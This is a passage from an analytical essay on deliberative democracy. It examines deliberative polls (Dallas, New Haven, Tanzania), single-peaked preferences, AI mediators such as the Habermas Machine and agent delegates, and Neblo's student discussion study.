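| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots after each election | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
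| Keep electing representatives from single-member districts | 46% | 40% | 39% | All of it |

Ranked-choice voting lets voters rank the candidates, so that their later choices can count if their first choice is eliminated. Among Republicans, support for restoring felons' voting rights went from 35 to 57 per cent, then back to 48. The lab concludes that the changes largely persisted, which is generous, since only about half of the change remained on four of the six questions. But the differences from the control group were still significant, unlike those for the policy views from Dallas. These participants were followed up after three months rather than ten, and had not just lived through most of a presidential campaign, so the comparison doesn't show that views about elections are more durable than views about immigration.

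The more recent polls have been smaller. In June 2025, voters from across Pennsylvania met for four days in Philadelphia to discuss immigration, the economy, health care and democracy. Helena's *America in One Room* page reports 175 participants and significant changes of opinion in both parties. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which the lab asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions. By the formula above, the margin of error is about 7 points for each of the two larger groups and about 14 for the Colorado group. The Colorado group could therefore split 60 to 40 on a question that would divide the whole state evenly.

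### Information with and without discussion

Two experiments suggest that a briefing sent by post, with no discussion to follow, would often change few minds.

The first took place in and around New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*, had 133 residents discuss how much passenger service the airport should offer and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. Everyone received briefing papers on both topics. On Saturday morning, eight groups chosen at random discussed the airport while the other eight discussed taxes. All the participants then filled in the questionnaire again before the groups switched topics.

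On taxes, the researchers scored opinion from −1, for full local control, to 1, for sharing that was voluntary or that the state encouraged but didn't require. By the end of the morning, the groups that had discussed taxes had moved 0.31 towards sharing since their first interview. The groups that had discussed the airport had the same papers but had hardly moved on taxes. Once they discussed taxes too, they moved by 0.32. The morning's discussion, including the session with experts, therefore seems to have produced most of the change.

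Opinion on the airport changed less, both sets of groups changed by statistically similar amounts, and most of the change seems to have come before Saturday, as people read the briefing and talked to family and friends. Farrar and colleagues suggest that residents had already thought about the airport. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles about expanding the airport and mentioned revenue-sharing only seven times. If they are right, a weekend's discussion changes opinion most on questions that people have barely considered.

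The second experiment compared information alone with information plus discussion. After Tanzania discovered large reserves of natural gas, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 adults on what the country should do with the revenue (*Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, 2020). One group watched a documentary about natural gas. Another watched it and also spent two days discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts. About 400 people attended the two-day event, according to the International Growth Centre's article *Can deliberative democracy cure Tanzania's resource curse?*

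Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (2017) found in *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?* that both groups learned about the same amount about natural gas, as far as a test could show. But only the people who took part in the discussions changed their opinions detectably, while their neighbours who had stayed at home did not.

These results count against the idea that discussion does no more than deliver facts. They do not show that talking to fellow citizens caused the difference, because in both experiments the people who held discussions also questioned experts. They also do not show whether the discussions helped people see what the facts implied or merely pressured them to change their minds.

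The Tanzanian participants moved toward expert opinion on some questions but not on others. Economists often advise countries with new oil or gas wealth to save much of it. The participants began with a strong preference for spending the money quickly, especially on health and education, and discussion reinforced it. They did move closer to standard economic advice on other points, such as limiting government borrowing and selling gas abroad instead of subsidizing fuel at home. Whether a poor country should spend a windfall on clinics now or save it depends partly on how much weight to give people alive today relative to later generations, and no one can determine that from a test about natural gas.

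### Single-peaked preferences

Before anyone can ask how much weight a group's judgment deserves, the group has to have one. Suppose that a town must choose between no tram, a short line and a long line, and that the residents fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No tram | Short line | Long line |
| B | Short line | Long line | No tram |
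| C | Long line | No tram | Short line |

Two thirds of the residents (groups A and C) prefer no tram to a short line. Two thirds (A and B) prefer a short line to a long one, and two thirds (B and C) prefer a long line to no tram. Each resident's preferences are consistent, but the town as a whole is in the same position as Femi with his three flats, because whichever option it chooses, a majority would rather have another. Condorcet discovered this problem too. Majority votes here can't show which option the residents judge best, so there is no clear X to put in line 1.

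The problem cannot arise if the residents' preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options can be put in an order such that every resident likes an option less the further it is from her favourite, in either direction. Suppose the order is no tram, short line, long line. A resident who most wants the long line must then prefer the short line to no tram. Group C breaks this pattern because its members want a long line or nothing. If everyone fits the pattern and we rank the residents by where their favourites fall in the order, the middle resident's favourite will beat or tie with every other option.

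Real groups almost never fit the pattern perfectly, so Farrar and colleagues measured how close they came:

S = (largest number of people whose preferences fit one arrangement of the options) / (number of people in the group)

In the tram example, S is two thirds because the arrangement fits groups A and B but not group C, and no other arrangement fits more groups. In New Haven, S rose from 0.52 to 0.80 on revenue-sharing and from 0.77 to 0.81 on the airport. Most of the increase on revenue-sharing came in whichever groups had just discussed it.

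The starting figures of 0.52 for revenue-sharing and 0.77 for the airport are closer than they look, because the minimum possible S depends on the number of options. If everyone ranks every option without ties, S cannot be lower than two thirds for the airport, which had three options, but can be as low as one third for revenue-sharing, which had four. S therefore started fairly near the bottom of its possible range on both issues, and rose much further within that range on revenue-sharing.

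Fishkin and Luskin interpret such results to mean that after discussion, people may not agree more, but they agree more about what they disagree about. This makes it easier to say what the group judges, but doesn't show that the judgment is right. The residents could all arrange the tram options in the same order and still choose the worst one. They may also have taken the arrangement from the experts. Farrar and colleagues themselves mention that participants may simply adopt an ordering that is conventional among political elites.

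### Who attends and who writes the briefing

Organizers choose at random whom to invite, but the people they invite decide whether to come. In New Haven, the researchers interviewed 1,032 people and paid each attendee 200 dollars, but only 133 people, about 13 per cent, attended. Suppose that organizers invite 1,000 people who are evenly divided over the tram, and that 15 per cent of its supporters and 10 per cent of its opponents accept. The event will begin with 75 supporters and 50 opponents, so 60 per cent of the participants will support the tram even though the town is evenly divided.

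Organizers can detect this kind of bias because the first survey also records the views of people who stayed at home. Fishkin and Luskin report that participants tend to be a little older, better educated and more interested in the topic than the rest of the sample, but that most differences are small. It is harder to find out whether participants are also more willing to change their minds. In Dallas, researchers asked participants and controls beforehand whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons and were thinking clearly, and the two groups gave very similar answers. This is somewhat reassuring, though a person's opinion of her opponents only roughly predicts how she will respond to them.

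Some people affected by a decision cannot be invited to deliberate on it. The Dallas sample consisted of registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants took part in the discussion of whether undocumented immigrants should have to leave. This falls short of Habermas's condition that no one with something relevant to contribute may be excluded.

The briefing is harder to test than the sample. In Tanzania, the researchers assigned moderators to groups at random and found that participants did not move towards their moderator's opinions. But a deliberative poll normally gives every participant the same briefing, so researchers cannot test its influence in this way. Comparing participants with a control group that reads nothing can show that the whole event changed people's views, but not whether another balanced briefing would have changed them in the same direction. In the climate round, almost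 every change favoured more action. The weight of the evidence may explain that, or the choice of questions and arguments may have contributed to it.

An advisory board with members from both sides makes an obvious slant less likely, but its members can share a blind spot, just as nobody writing the burglary briefing thought of the bus journey to the prison. The board also has to decide which arguments are important enough to include, which is partly a value judgment. Fishkin has been closely involved in most of this research. He co-wrote the Dallas, New Haven and Tanzanian studies and holds the trademark on the name "Deliberative Polling". He and his colleagues have made the Dallas and Tanzanian data public, so critics can redo their calculations. Testing the briefing would require a new experiment in which two boards, working independently, each wrote a version and the organizers gave each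 version to a random half of the groups.

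## Consensus statements written by an AI mediator

A deliberative poll records what each participant thinks at the end of a weekend, but it doesn't give the participants a text they can all accept. Many groups need one, including negotiators and citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen citizens discuss a public question and make recommendations. An AI mediator can write such a text in seconds from opinions that people type at home. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

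The study's data were collected in 2023 with versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model that was already old when the results appeared in October 2024. Much stronger models exist now, so the results are a poor guide to how well a current system could write a statement. They are still useful for asking what follows when a group endorses such a statement.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Suppose five people are considering whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talk to one another. Each communicates only with the system, an arrangement called caucus mediation because human mediators also meet the parties separately, in caucus, before making a proposal. The procedure for one question takes about 15 minutes:

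1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private, in 10 to 200 words. Most people state a position and give a reason for it.
2. A language model takes all the opinions as input and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, much smaller model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots and works out which candidate would win a ranked-choice election. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce a few winners.
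5. The members read these winning statements, rate them and rank them. Their real rankings decide which one goes forward.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement. The system uses the opinions, the statement and the critiques to produce revised statements, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one, and say whether their own views have changed.

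The second model gives each candidate a score for each member. The researchers trained it on rankings by earlier participants, using a standard formula:

probability that a member prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point higher than B for a particular member, the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that she will prefer A. The first model learned from statements that earlier participants had rated highly. Neither model checks whether a statement is true.

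The election compares the candidates two at a time, and a candidate that beats every other one wins. A further rule settles cycles like the one in the tram example. The method also prevents similar candidates from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five members each favour a different wording of the same compromise, and the other two favour a rival statement. If only first choices counted, the rival would win with two votes, although the other three members prefer any version of the compromise to it. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed.

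### Comparison with human mediators

The researchers recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. The other members compared the mediator's statement with one from the Habermas Machine. There was no critique stage. They preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent.

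The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected both rankings and ratings. Participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements when length was accounted for. A separate panel of 155 raters found them clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The panel saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The paper's opening summary lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages, but this comparison does not support that claim.

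Across three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one about two thirds of the time. To test whether this was only because they had put more work into it by then, Tessler and colleagues had 50 new groups write critiques and then compare statements from two versions of the system, one that used the critiques and one that did not. The groups preferred the statements from the version that used the critiques, so the critiques themselves made a difference.

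### Whether groups moved closer together

Participants also rated their own position on each question, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", before and after the whole session. The researchers summarized each group's ratings in one figure:

group agreement = the difference between the percentage who agree and the percentage who disagree

A group of five that divides three to two scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100. In the three main sets of groups, the score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points, or about 8 on average. When one member switches from the minority to the majority, the group's score rises by 40, so one such switch in every five groups would raise the average by 8. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent in the first set, and by similar amounts in the others.

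Agreement did not rise in another 75 groups, whose members read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. This suggests that learning what others thought was not enough to bring people closer together. It also makes conformity a less likely explanation, since people who read four other opinions can see when they are outnumbered. But these groups skipped the critique stage, so they also spent less time thinking about each question. Groups with human mediators partly address that concern, because they skipped the critique stage too. In an exploratory analysis, they moved together by a similar amount in rounds where the human's statement had beaten the machine's. If that result is reliable, a good statement of common ground is what helps people agree, whether a person or a machine writes it.

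Participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards the rest of their group. Tessler and colleagues suggest that finding a good statement allowed people to change their views. The causation could also run the other way, because people already moving towards their group's view would find its statement easier to endorse.

### How much weight minority opinions received

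To measure whose views a statement reflected, the researchers used software that converts a text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. For each question they drew a line between a text that plainly disagreed and one that plainly agreed, and located every opinion and statement along it. They then estimated the weight w that best fits

position of the statement = w × minority position + (1 − w) × majority position

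On average, 29 per cent of a group's members held the minority view. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to the minority's size. Their weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, presumably because members of the minority had more to object to and the system used their critiques. If the majority is at 1 and the minority at −1, the revision moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, which is closer to the middle but still on the majority's side.

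Participants tended to move the other way, towards the majority. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. Some people may find a majority position easier to accept once their objection has been acknowledged. The researchers found no relationship between how often groups shifted towards the majority and how many of their statements leaned that way.

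These measurements show how far a text leans towards yes or no, but not whether it includes the minority's reasons. Suppose a member opposes votes at 16 because she thinks schools would become campaign grounds. The statement might say only that "some members have concerns", which could move it towards her side without giving her reason.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most of the participants came from an online recruitment platform. For the last experiment, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organization that helps to run citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks, and every group considered the same nine questions. Support for five positions rose by enough to suggest a common shift:

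| Position | Before | After | Probability of so large a shift in ratings by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Below 0.1% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | Below 0.1% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Below 5% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Below 5% |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% | Below 5% |

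Opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. The evidence for the last three rows of the table is weak. Even if nobody's views had changed, nine independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive 37 per cent of the time. The assembly also had no control group of the kind Fishkin uses, so news events could have caused some of the changes.

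Even if some 40 groups talk separately and move in the same direction, they may not confirm one another as Condorcet's independent voters do, because they all used the same model. It might have influenced them all in the same way, like the single newspaper that 101 voters copied. Tessler and colleagues looked for such an influence and found no evidence that groups moved further towards a position when the system's statements leaned further towards it. Their test would not detect a model that left the same good argument out of every statement.

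The British assembly left out the fact-gathering and expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include. Participants could learn from the group statements, but those drew only on what members already believed and what the model added. In Dallas, Democrats' support for a higher minimum wage fell after the briefing and expert sessions, whereas support for raising it rose in the British assembly. The countries and proposals were different, so the contrast may have nothing to do with experts. But the experiment doesn't show what the British participants would think after considering how employers might respond.

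### Endorsing a statement, changing one's mind and having better reasons

A person endorses a statement when she agrees with its text. She changes her mind when her own position on the question changes. She has better reasons when her view rests on more accurate beliefs, or on arguments that stand up better to objections. Any of these can happen without the others. Suppose Priya opposes the tram, and her group's statement is that the town needs better public transport and should examine the costs carefully. She can endorse every word and oppose the tram as firmly as before. Her neighbour Tom might come to support the tram because the statement is well written, even though the fare in it is wrong. A third resident, who already supports the tram, might read a detailed objection, find a convincing answer to it and so have better reasons for the same view.

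Tessler and colleagues measured endorsement directly and trained their system to maximize it. They measured changes of mind by comparing participants' positions before and after, and by asking them whether their views had changed. Participants reported no change in 60.3 per cent of rounds, a move closer to the group's view in 30.1 per cent, and some other change in 4.6 per cent.

The same survey asked participants which text best expressed their current view, and in two thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over the opinion they had written themselves. If both figures cover the same rounds, then in at least 27 per cent of them a participant reported no change of view and still preferred the group's words to her own. She may have thought the statement put her view better, or that it added things she already believed. Either would be a good reason to endorse it without having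 changed her mind.

The experiments did not measure whether participants ended up with better reasons. Participants rated the quality of the argument in each statement, which shows how convincing they found the text, not whether it was sound or whether they had adopted its reasoning. Unlike the Australian and Tanzanian polls, the experiments did not test participants' knowledge.

This limits what the results contribute to the argument from preference to value. They establish a version of line 1, that people in a group endorse X after writing an opinion, reading a summary of a few other people's opinions and criticizing it. For this to give X evidential weight, line 2 would have to be that people are more likely to be right under those conditions. The conditions include equal voice and a chance to answer objections, but accurate information only if the members happen to bring it. Tessler and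 colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement, and recommend making the system one part of a larger process. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues explained that the original system was deliberately designed to combine people's contributions fairly, leaving aside their quality.

### Agreement as a goal

Several philosophers and political theorists object to making agreement the goal. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI could help people deliberate but thinks that generating consensus automatically raises problems about the nature of the agreement, who is included and the kind of rationality built into the system. A participant may rank a statement first only because it is the least bad option, much as the thirsty villagers agreed to the well owner's price.

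Tessler and colleagues anticipated the objection and reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions instead of expressing a single view. People may endorse it because they think the process was fair, even if they still disagree, and their views may continue to differ afterwards. This is a reasonable defence of the statements, but it changes what we can infer from endorsement. If Priya endorses a statement because she was heard, it may have some procedural weight for her, but her endorsement is not evidence that its recommendation is right, because she may not believe that it is.

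The reply also doesn't remove the pressure towards vagueness. The system can produce the statement "we disagree about whether 16-year-olds are mature enough to vote", but that statement wins only if the predicted rankings place it above one like "maturity is an important consideration", which nobody would dispute.

Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* argues that the system's designers misread Habermas, who expects participants to be open to agreement but allows that they may never reach it. It also argues that the machine cannot end with the discovery that two positions are irreconcilable, and that it counts as a failure if it produces no agreement. The machine indeed cannot end with that discovery, because an election always has a winner. But the researchers also recorded how strongly people endorsed the winning statement, and more than 60 per cent of the groups in the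 first set still weren't unanimous at the end. Publishing those figures alongside the statement would let everyone see that the group remained divided, which the statement alone would conceal.

### Choices built into the system

Palomo Hernández also examines how the designers chose the questions. They wrote 175 samples, had a language model generate 10,000 more, and removed those they thought might provoke offensive comments, which left about 5,500. The samples included a question on whether horoscopes are good for people to read, but none on regulating large technology companies. Another was whether to "further increase" taxes on corporations, which suggests that these taxes have already risen. Palomo Hernández thinks a political community should set its own agenda, but concedes that the machine could just as easily work on questions the participants choose. This part of the criticism applies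 more to the experiments than to the system.

The criticism that the machine's standard of fairness is utilitarian is partly out of date. It applies to an earlier version of the system, which chose the statement with the highest total predicted agreement. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead. Tessler and colleagues (2026) explain that adding up scores assumes that strength of feeling can be compared between people, and rewards those who exaggerate. They add that an organizer could change the voting rule to give minorities more influence, which confirms that the rule is a choice the designers make.

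Equal votes in the simulated election do not guarantee equal influence either. If the second model predicts rankings well for four members but badly for the fifth, who writes in a regional dialect, the ballot predicted for her counts as much as theirs but may favor statements she dislikes. She gives her own ranking later and can choose only among the statements that reached her. Tessler and colleagues recognize this danger in their 2026 paper and suggest showing people the rankings predicted for them so they can correct mistakes.

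Palomo Hernández's most serious criticism is that the system takes people's preferences as given and looks for the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation should help people decide what to prefer. Some participants did change their positions, although the researchers had trained the system only to produce statements people would endorse. This is only a partial answer to the criticism, because participants never had to defend their views to someone who disagreed, and they could read a criticism of those views only if the summary included it. A shopkeeper who wants longer sentences for crimes never has to find a reason that the mother of a boy on probation could accept, because the system looks for wording they would both endorse.

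The philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a related complaint in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*. He doubts that people who sit alone and exchange text with a machine are deliberating at all, and notes that the study did not measure respect, trust or understanding between participants. Deliberative polls have found such effects, including warmer feelings between Democrats and Republicans after Dallas. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues accepted that private mediation may lose some of this, but replied that it also frees people from the wish to please the group, and that the importance of personal contact depends on the purpose. Former enemies negotiating a peace may need to trust each other more than they need a text, which may not be true of a committee that has to agree on the wording of a report.

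### Larger groups

The case for AI mediation depends on its use in groups much larger than five, because five people have little need for a machine to summarize their opinions. The 2026 paper presents AI mediation as a response to what Fishkin calls a trilemma, in which existing institutions achieve at most two of three goals: participation by everyone, an equal say for everyone and careful thought by everyone. A national vote includes everyone equally but requires no discussion, while a deliberative poll provides discussion and equality for only a few hundred people.

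Tessler and colleagues propose reaching larger numbers of people in stages. A thousand residents would form a hundred tables of ten, and each table would produce a statement. Clusters of ten tables would then combine their statements, and the ten clusters would combine theirs. Residents could inspect the text at every stage. The researchers warn that seeking endorsement from so many people may lead to short, bland statements, and that a summary of a thousand opinions is hard to check. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works at that scale.

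Unusual points are especially likely to disappear. If a point that only one resident raises, such as the bus journey to the prison, has an even chance of surviving each of the three stages, it has a one-in-eight chance of reaching the final statement. Language models may make this worse. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite Zhu and colleagues (2025), among others, as finding that minority viewpoints are often under-represented both in the text that models learn from and in the summaries they write. The weight of 0.36 in the revised statements is consistent with this finding, because it comes from small groups whose members could object to the first draft, and it measures only how far a statement leaned. It gives an organizer a reason to keep the critique stage, but it does not show that a summary of ten thousand comments would represent minority views if nobody could correct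 it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a system that would let people trace what happened to their contributions. It would link each clause of a statement to the opinions that seem to have produced it, then test each link by removing an opinion and rewriting the clause. If the clause comes out the same, that opinion probably did not affect it. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, and every statement would have to name at least one unresolved conflict of values. Zaghouani does not report a trial with real participants. The system would help the resident whose point about the bus has vanished, if she takes the time to check.

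### Delegates that deliberate for people

Some systems save people time by removing them from the discussion. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file. It then joins discussions at regular intervals, whether or not the user knows about them, as long as it judges that the file contains enough about her views. In each discussion it writes an opinion in her name, ranks the candidate statements and sometimes adds one. The site chooses the winning statement by the same voting method as the Habermas Machine and updates the result whenever anything changes. Users can edit whatever their agents have written, and a weekly email shows each user the agent's action most likely to have misrepresented her.

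By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents had written on their own began with the same phrase. Agents with longer files on their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may already have more unusual views. Still, the results suggest that an agent without specific instructions writes what its language model would produce anyway. If so, a discussion among 54 agents may contain far fewer than 54 independent opinions.

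Agents running on the site itself had submitted opinions for 91 people, and only 8 of those people ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with the opinions or never looked at them. A revision does not show whether the user is correcting her agent or has changed her mind.

The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a final statement, using two language models as judges. The site's own method produced the statements that best represented the agents' opinions, but both judges found them rather short of practical detail. Asking a model to "be specific" produced more practical statements. Low and colleagues say that agents did not recognize these as their own, but the two judges disagreed with each other about that. One preferred the specific statement to a plain summary in 26 per cent of the comparisons that gave a clear result, and the other in 87 per cent. A trade-off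 between agreement and substance is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it, especially since no users judged the statements.

Suppose Ines told her agent last spring that she cares about clean air and hates noise. In June, the agent joins a discussion about a proposed tram, reads fifty opinions and writes that Ines supports the tram if construction stops at night. This may be a good guess about Ines, but nobody holds the opinion yet. Ines has never heard of the proposal, so she hasn't made a considered judgment about it. The opinion isn't the agent's either, since Low and colleagues say that their agents have no perspectives of their own.

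A defender of delegates could appeal to the guess as a prediction of what Ines would think after a good discussion, but that would again be hypothetical agreement, and someone would have to show that the prediction was accurate. Low and colleagues describe a standard, proposed by other researchers, on which an agent represents a person faithfully if it brings about the same collective outcome as she would have. This standard is too easy to meet in a large group. If the tram wins by 60 votes to 40, an agent could cast Ines's vote the wrong way without changing the outcome. Even an agent that predicted her vote perfectly might only be predicting what she would say if asked today. To predict her considered judgment, it would have to predict how she would respond to arguments she has never heard, and a file of her existing opinions provides little evidence of that.

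Delegating a decision can give someone a procedural reason to accept the result, even without any such prediction. A shareholder who appoints a proxy to vote at a company meeting has a reason to accept the outcome even if she never reads the agenda. If Ines knowingly gave her agent the same authority, she would have a similar reason to accept what it agreed to. But her authorization gives her neighbours no evidence about whether the tram is a good idea.

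She could still make the view her own by reading what the agent had written, considering the best arguments against it and deciding that she agreed. It would then be her considered judgment, even if the agent had drafted the words. The participants who criticized and ranked the Habermas Machine's statements did some of this, though only for a few minutes and without expert help. It is not known whether Habermolt's users ever do it, because the site cannot yet measure whether their own views change. Doing it would also take much of the time that the agent was supposed to save them.

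## Telling a better-founded view from a merely changed one

Suppose five residents arrive at a weekend discussion opposed to the tram and leave supporting it. A survey taken before and after the weekend would record the same change for all five, but their reasons differ. Lena had thought the line would miss the hospital, until she saw the route map. Marek saw that everyone else at his table now supported the tram, and he did not want to be the only one against it. Rosa was exhausted by Sunday afternoon and ticked boxes to go home. Sam sat next to a retired barrister who could answer every objection. Vera learned a great deal from the briefing, which did not mention the bus routes that the tram would replace.

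Lena's change of mind gives an outsider some reason to think better of the tram, but Marek's doesn't, because he would have agreed with his table whatever it decided. If something would move people towards the tram just as readily whether or not the tram is a good idea, the likelihood ratio is one, and the change shouldn't alter a sceptic's estimate. Sam's change may be some evidence if the barrister's answers were sound. Vera's is harder to judge, because everything she learned was true.

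In *Change for the Better?*, Neblo finds a "buried premise" in the usual case for deliberation. Supporters argue that deliberation is an attractive ideal and changes people's opinions, so governments should use more of it. But that conclusion follows only if opinions change mainly in the ways the ideal describes. If discussion changes them through conformity or social power, it could worsen existing inequalities.

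### Six tests of a changed view

Researchers cannot directly observe why Marek changed his mind, so they look for signs that would distinguish his change from Lena's. The most common sign is a gain in knowledge. If learning caused the shift, the people who learned most should have moved furthest, as they did in the polls that Fishkin and Luskin reviewed. Rosa, who had stopped paying attention, would fail this test. But attentive people may both learn more and listen more closely to the barrister, so learning and opinion change can go together without one causing the other. A quiz covers only the facts its writers thought of, and Vera would get full marks on a quiz about her briefing. In Tanzania, learning the facts was not enough to change people's opinions, so a gain in knowledge may not fully explain a shift.

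A second test is whether the change lasts. If Rosa answers the same questions a month later after a good night's sleep, her old view will probably return. Marek's may return too, once he is away from his table. But the test can mislead. Lena might return to her old view only because she forgot the route map, and people can hold a false belief for decades.

Organizers can also compare groups that met separately. A barrister can win over the table he sits at, but his influence cannot explain a shift at forty tables. If each table were equally likely to move either way, the chance that thirty or more of the forty moved towards the tram would be about one in a thousand. Such a result therefore points to something the tables had in common. That could be the strength of the case for the tram, but could equally be the briefing, the experts or a newspaper that everyone had read beforehand.

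To separate these, organizers can vary one feature of the event at random and check whether the result changes. The New Haven researchers did this with the order of topics, and the Tanzanian researchers with the moderators. Organizers could also vary the framing, telling half the tables that the tram will cost 100 million and the other half that it will cost each household 40 a year for 25 years. If support is much higher in the second half, some people's views depend on how the briefing expresses the cost. The difference does not show which half was misled, since the large total may alarm people too much and the small annual sum may reassure them too much. A result that stays the same has been tested only against the feature that was varied, so a prejudice that every participant brought from home would survive any order of topics and any moderator.

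A more demanding test is to have people state the other side's case. Lena could write the best argument she can against the tram, and committed opponents of the tram could say whether they recognize it as theirs. Marek and Rosa would probably do badly. Researchers in Dallas asked participants an easier question, whether their opponents had good reasons, and a polite person can say yes without being able to name one. But stating the other side's case also takes skill in arguing and writing. Competitive debaters learn to argue whichever side they are assigned, so they can pass without having weighed the arguments, and a resident who has weighed them carefully may fail because they write badly.

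Finally, organizers can ask people afterwards whether they stand by the change in their views. If Marek admits that he only went along with his table, that is good evidence against giving his new view extra weight. His endorsing the change would show very little, because successful manipulation also leaves people satisfied with their new views. Suppose the barrister invented half his figures. Sam believes the figures, so he also believes that good evidence convinced him, and he will say so when asked. The question is more useful if organizers first tell him how his view came about. If Sam learns that half the figures were invented and still supports the tram, his support does not rest on those figures alone.

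The tests are stronger together because they rule out different causes. Rosa is likely to fail several of them, but Vera could pass nearly all. She knows more than she did, her view may last, every table read the same briefing, and she can repeat the briefing's arguments against the tram. Only a different briefing, or someone who told her about the buses, would expose the problem.

### Neblo's search for the causes

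Neblo, a political scientist at Ohio State University, looked for the causes more directly. His data come from 1995, when 270 students at six Midwestern universities discussed three American controversies in 54 groups of five. The students at each site lived together and knew one another well. Each group included at least one self-described liberal and one conservative, had no moderator, and had to reach a decision. The students also stated their views privately about five weeks before the discussion and about five weeks after.

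Neblo derived a set of predictions from deliberative theory and tested them together, because a rival explanation might account for one or two of them but probably not all. For example, Neblo expected a student's position between liberal and conservative to predict her answers less well after discussion, on the theory that people who deliberate stop asking what they want as individuals and start asking what the group should do. If discussion only helped people apply the principles they already held, her position should predict her answers better afterwards.

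| | Affirmative action | Gay people in the military | Flat tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups whose decision differed from their members' median view beforehand | 78% | 37% | 50% |
| Overall shift in private opinion after five weeks | Towards allowing it | Towards allowing them to serve | None detectable |
| Fall in the effect of ideology on opinion | 74% | 21% | 19% |
| Influence of dominant personalities on the group's decision | Almost none | Slight | Strong |

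Only the first of the three falls in the effect of ideology was statistically significant. Affirmative action, which gives some preference to groups that have suffered discrimination, also produced the clearest results in other ways. The number of students who thought it always wrong fell from 113 to 68, and the number who would give race and sex some consideration, with merit still the most important, rose from 41 to 92. Recordings of the discussions show how this happened. Opponents nearly always began by attacking quotas. Other students corrected this misunderstanding of the questionnaire by pointing out that two of the more permissive options did not involve quotas, and many of the opponents then had little left to object to.

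Another prediction was that discussion would remove the influence of hostility, so that students who felt coldly towards a group would move towards the views of those who felt warmly, instead of both sides meeting in the middle. On affirmative action, students who felt coldly towards Black people did move this way. On military service, students who felt coldly towards gay people and those who felt warmly both moderated their views. The prediction assumes that dislike of a group is a bad reason for a policy. Most readers will accept that assumption, but it does not come from the data.

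The students' discussions of a flat tax, under which everyone pays the same rate, show what can happen when people lack information. More than a third of the groups confused a flat tax with simplifying the tax system, and many students felt they did not know enough to decide. On this question, students with forceful personalities had much more influence over their group's decision than others, and students from racial minorities had less. Neblo suggests that when people have little relevant knowledge, socially powerful but irrelevant factors shape the decision instead.

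Conformity could still explain some of the results that Neblo credits to deliberation. In a mixed group, a conservative who drifts towards the others will end up with a view that her ideology predicts less well. The private follow-up makes this less likely, although the students were still living with the people they might have wanted to please. Neblo also found that on affirmative action and military service, students' final opinions were more closely related to those of the group members they respected than to their own original opinions. Friendship, trust and frequent contact had no detectable effect. Respect for someone's opinions is a better reason to listen than friendship is. But those members had been through the same discussion, so a match between their final views and the students' does not show who persuaded whom.

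Students who did not take part had more stable opinions over the same period, which suggests that outside events did not cause the shifts. But Neblo could not randomly assign students to that comparison group, because doing so would have broken up the friendships he wanted to study.

### The law of group polarization

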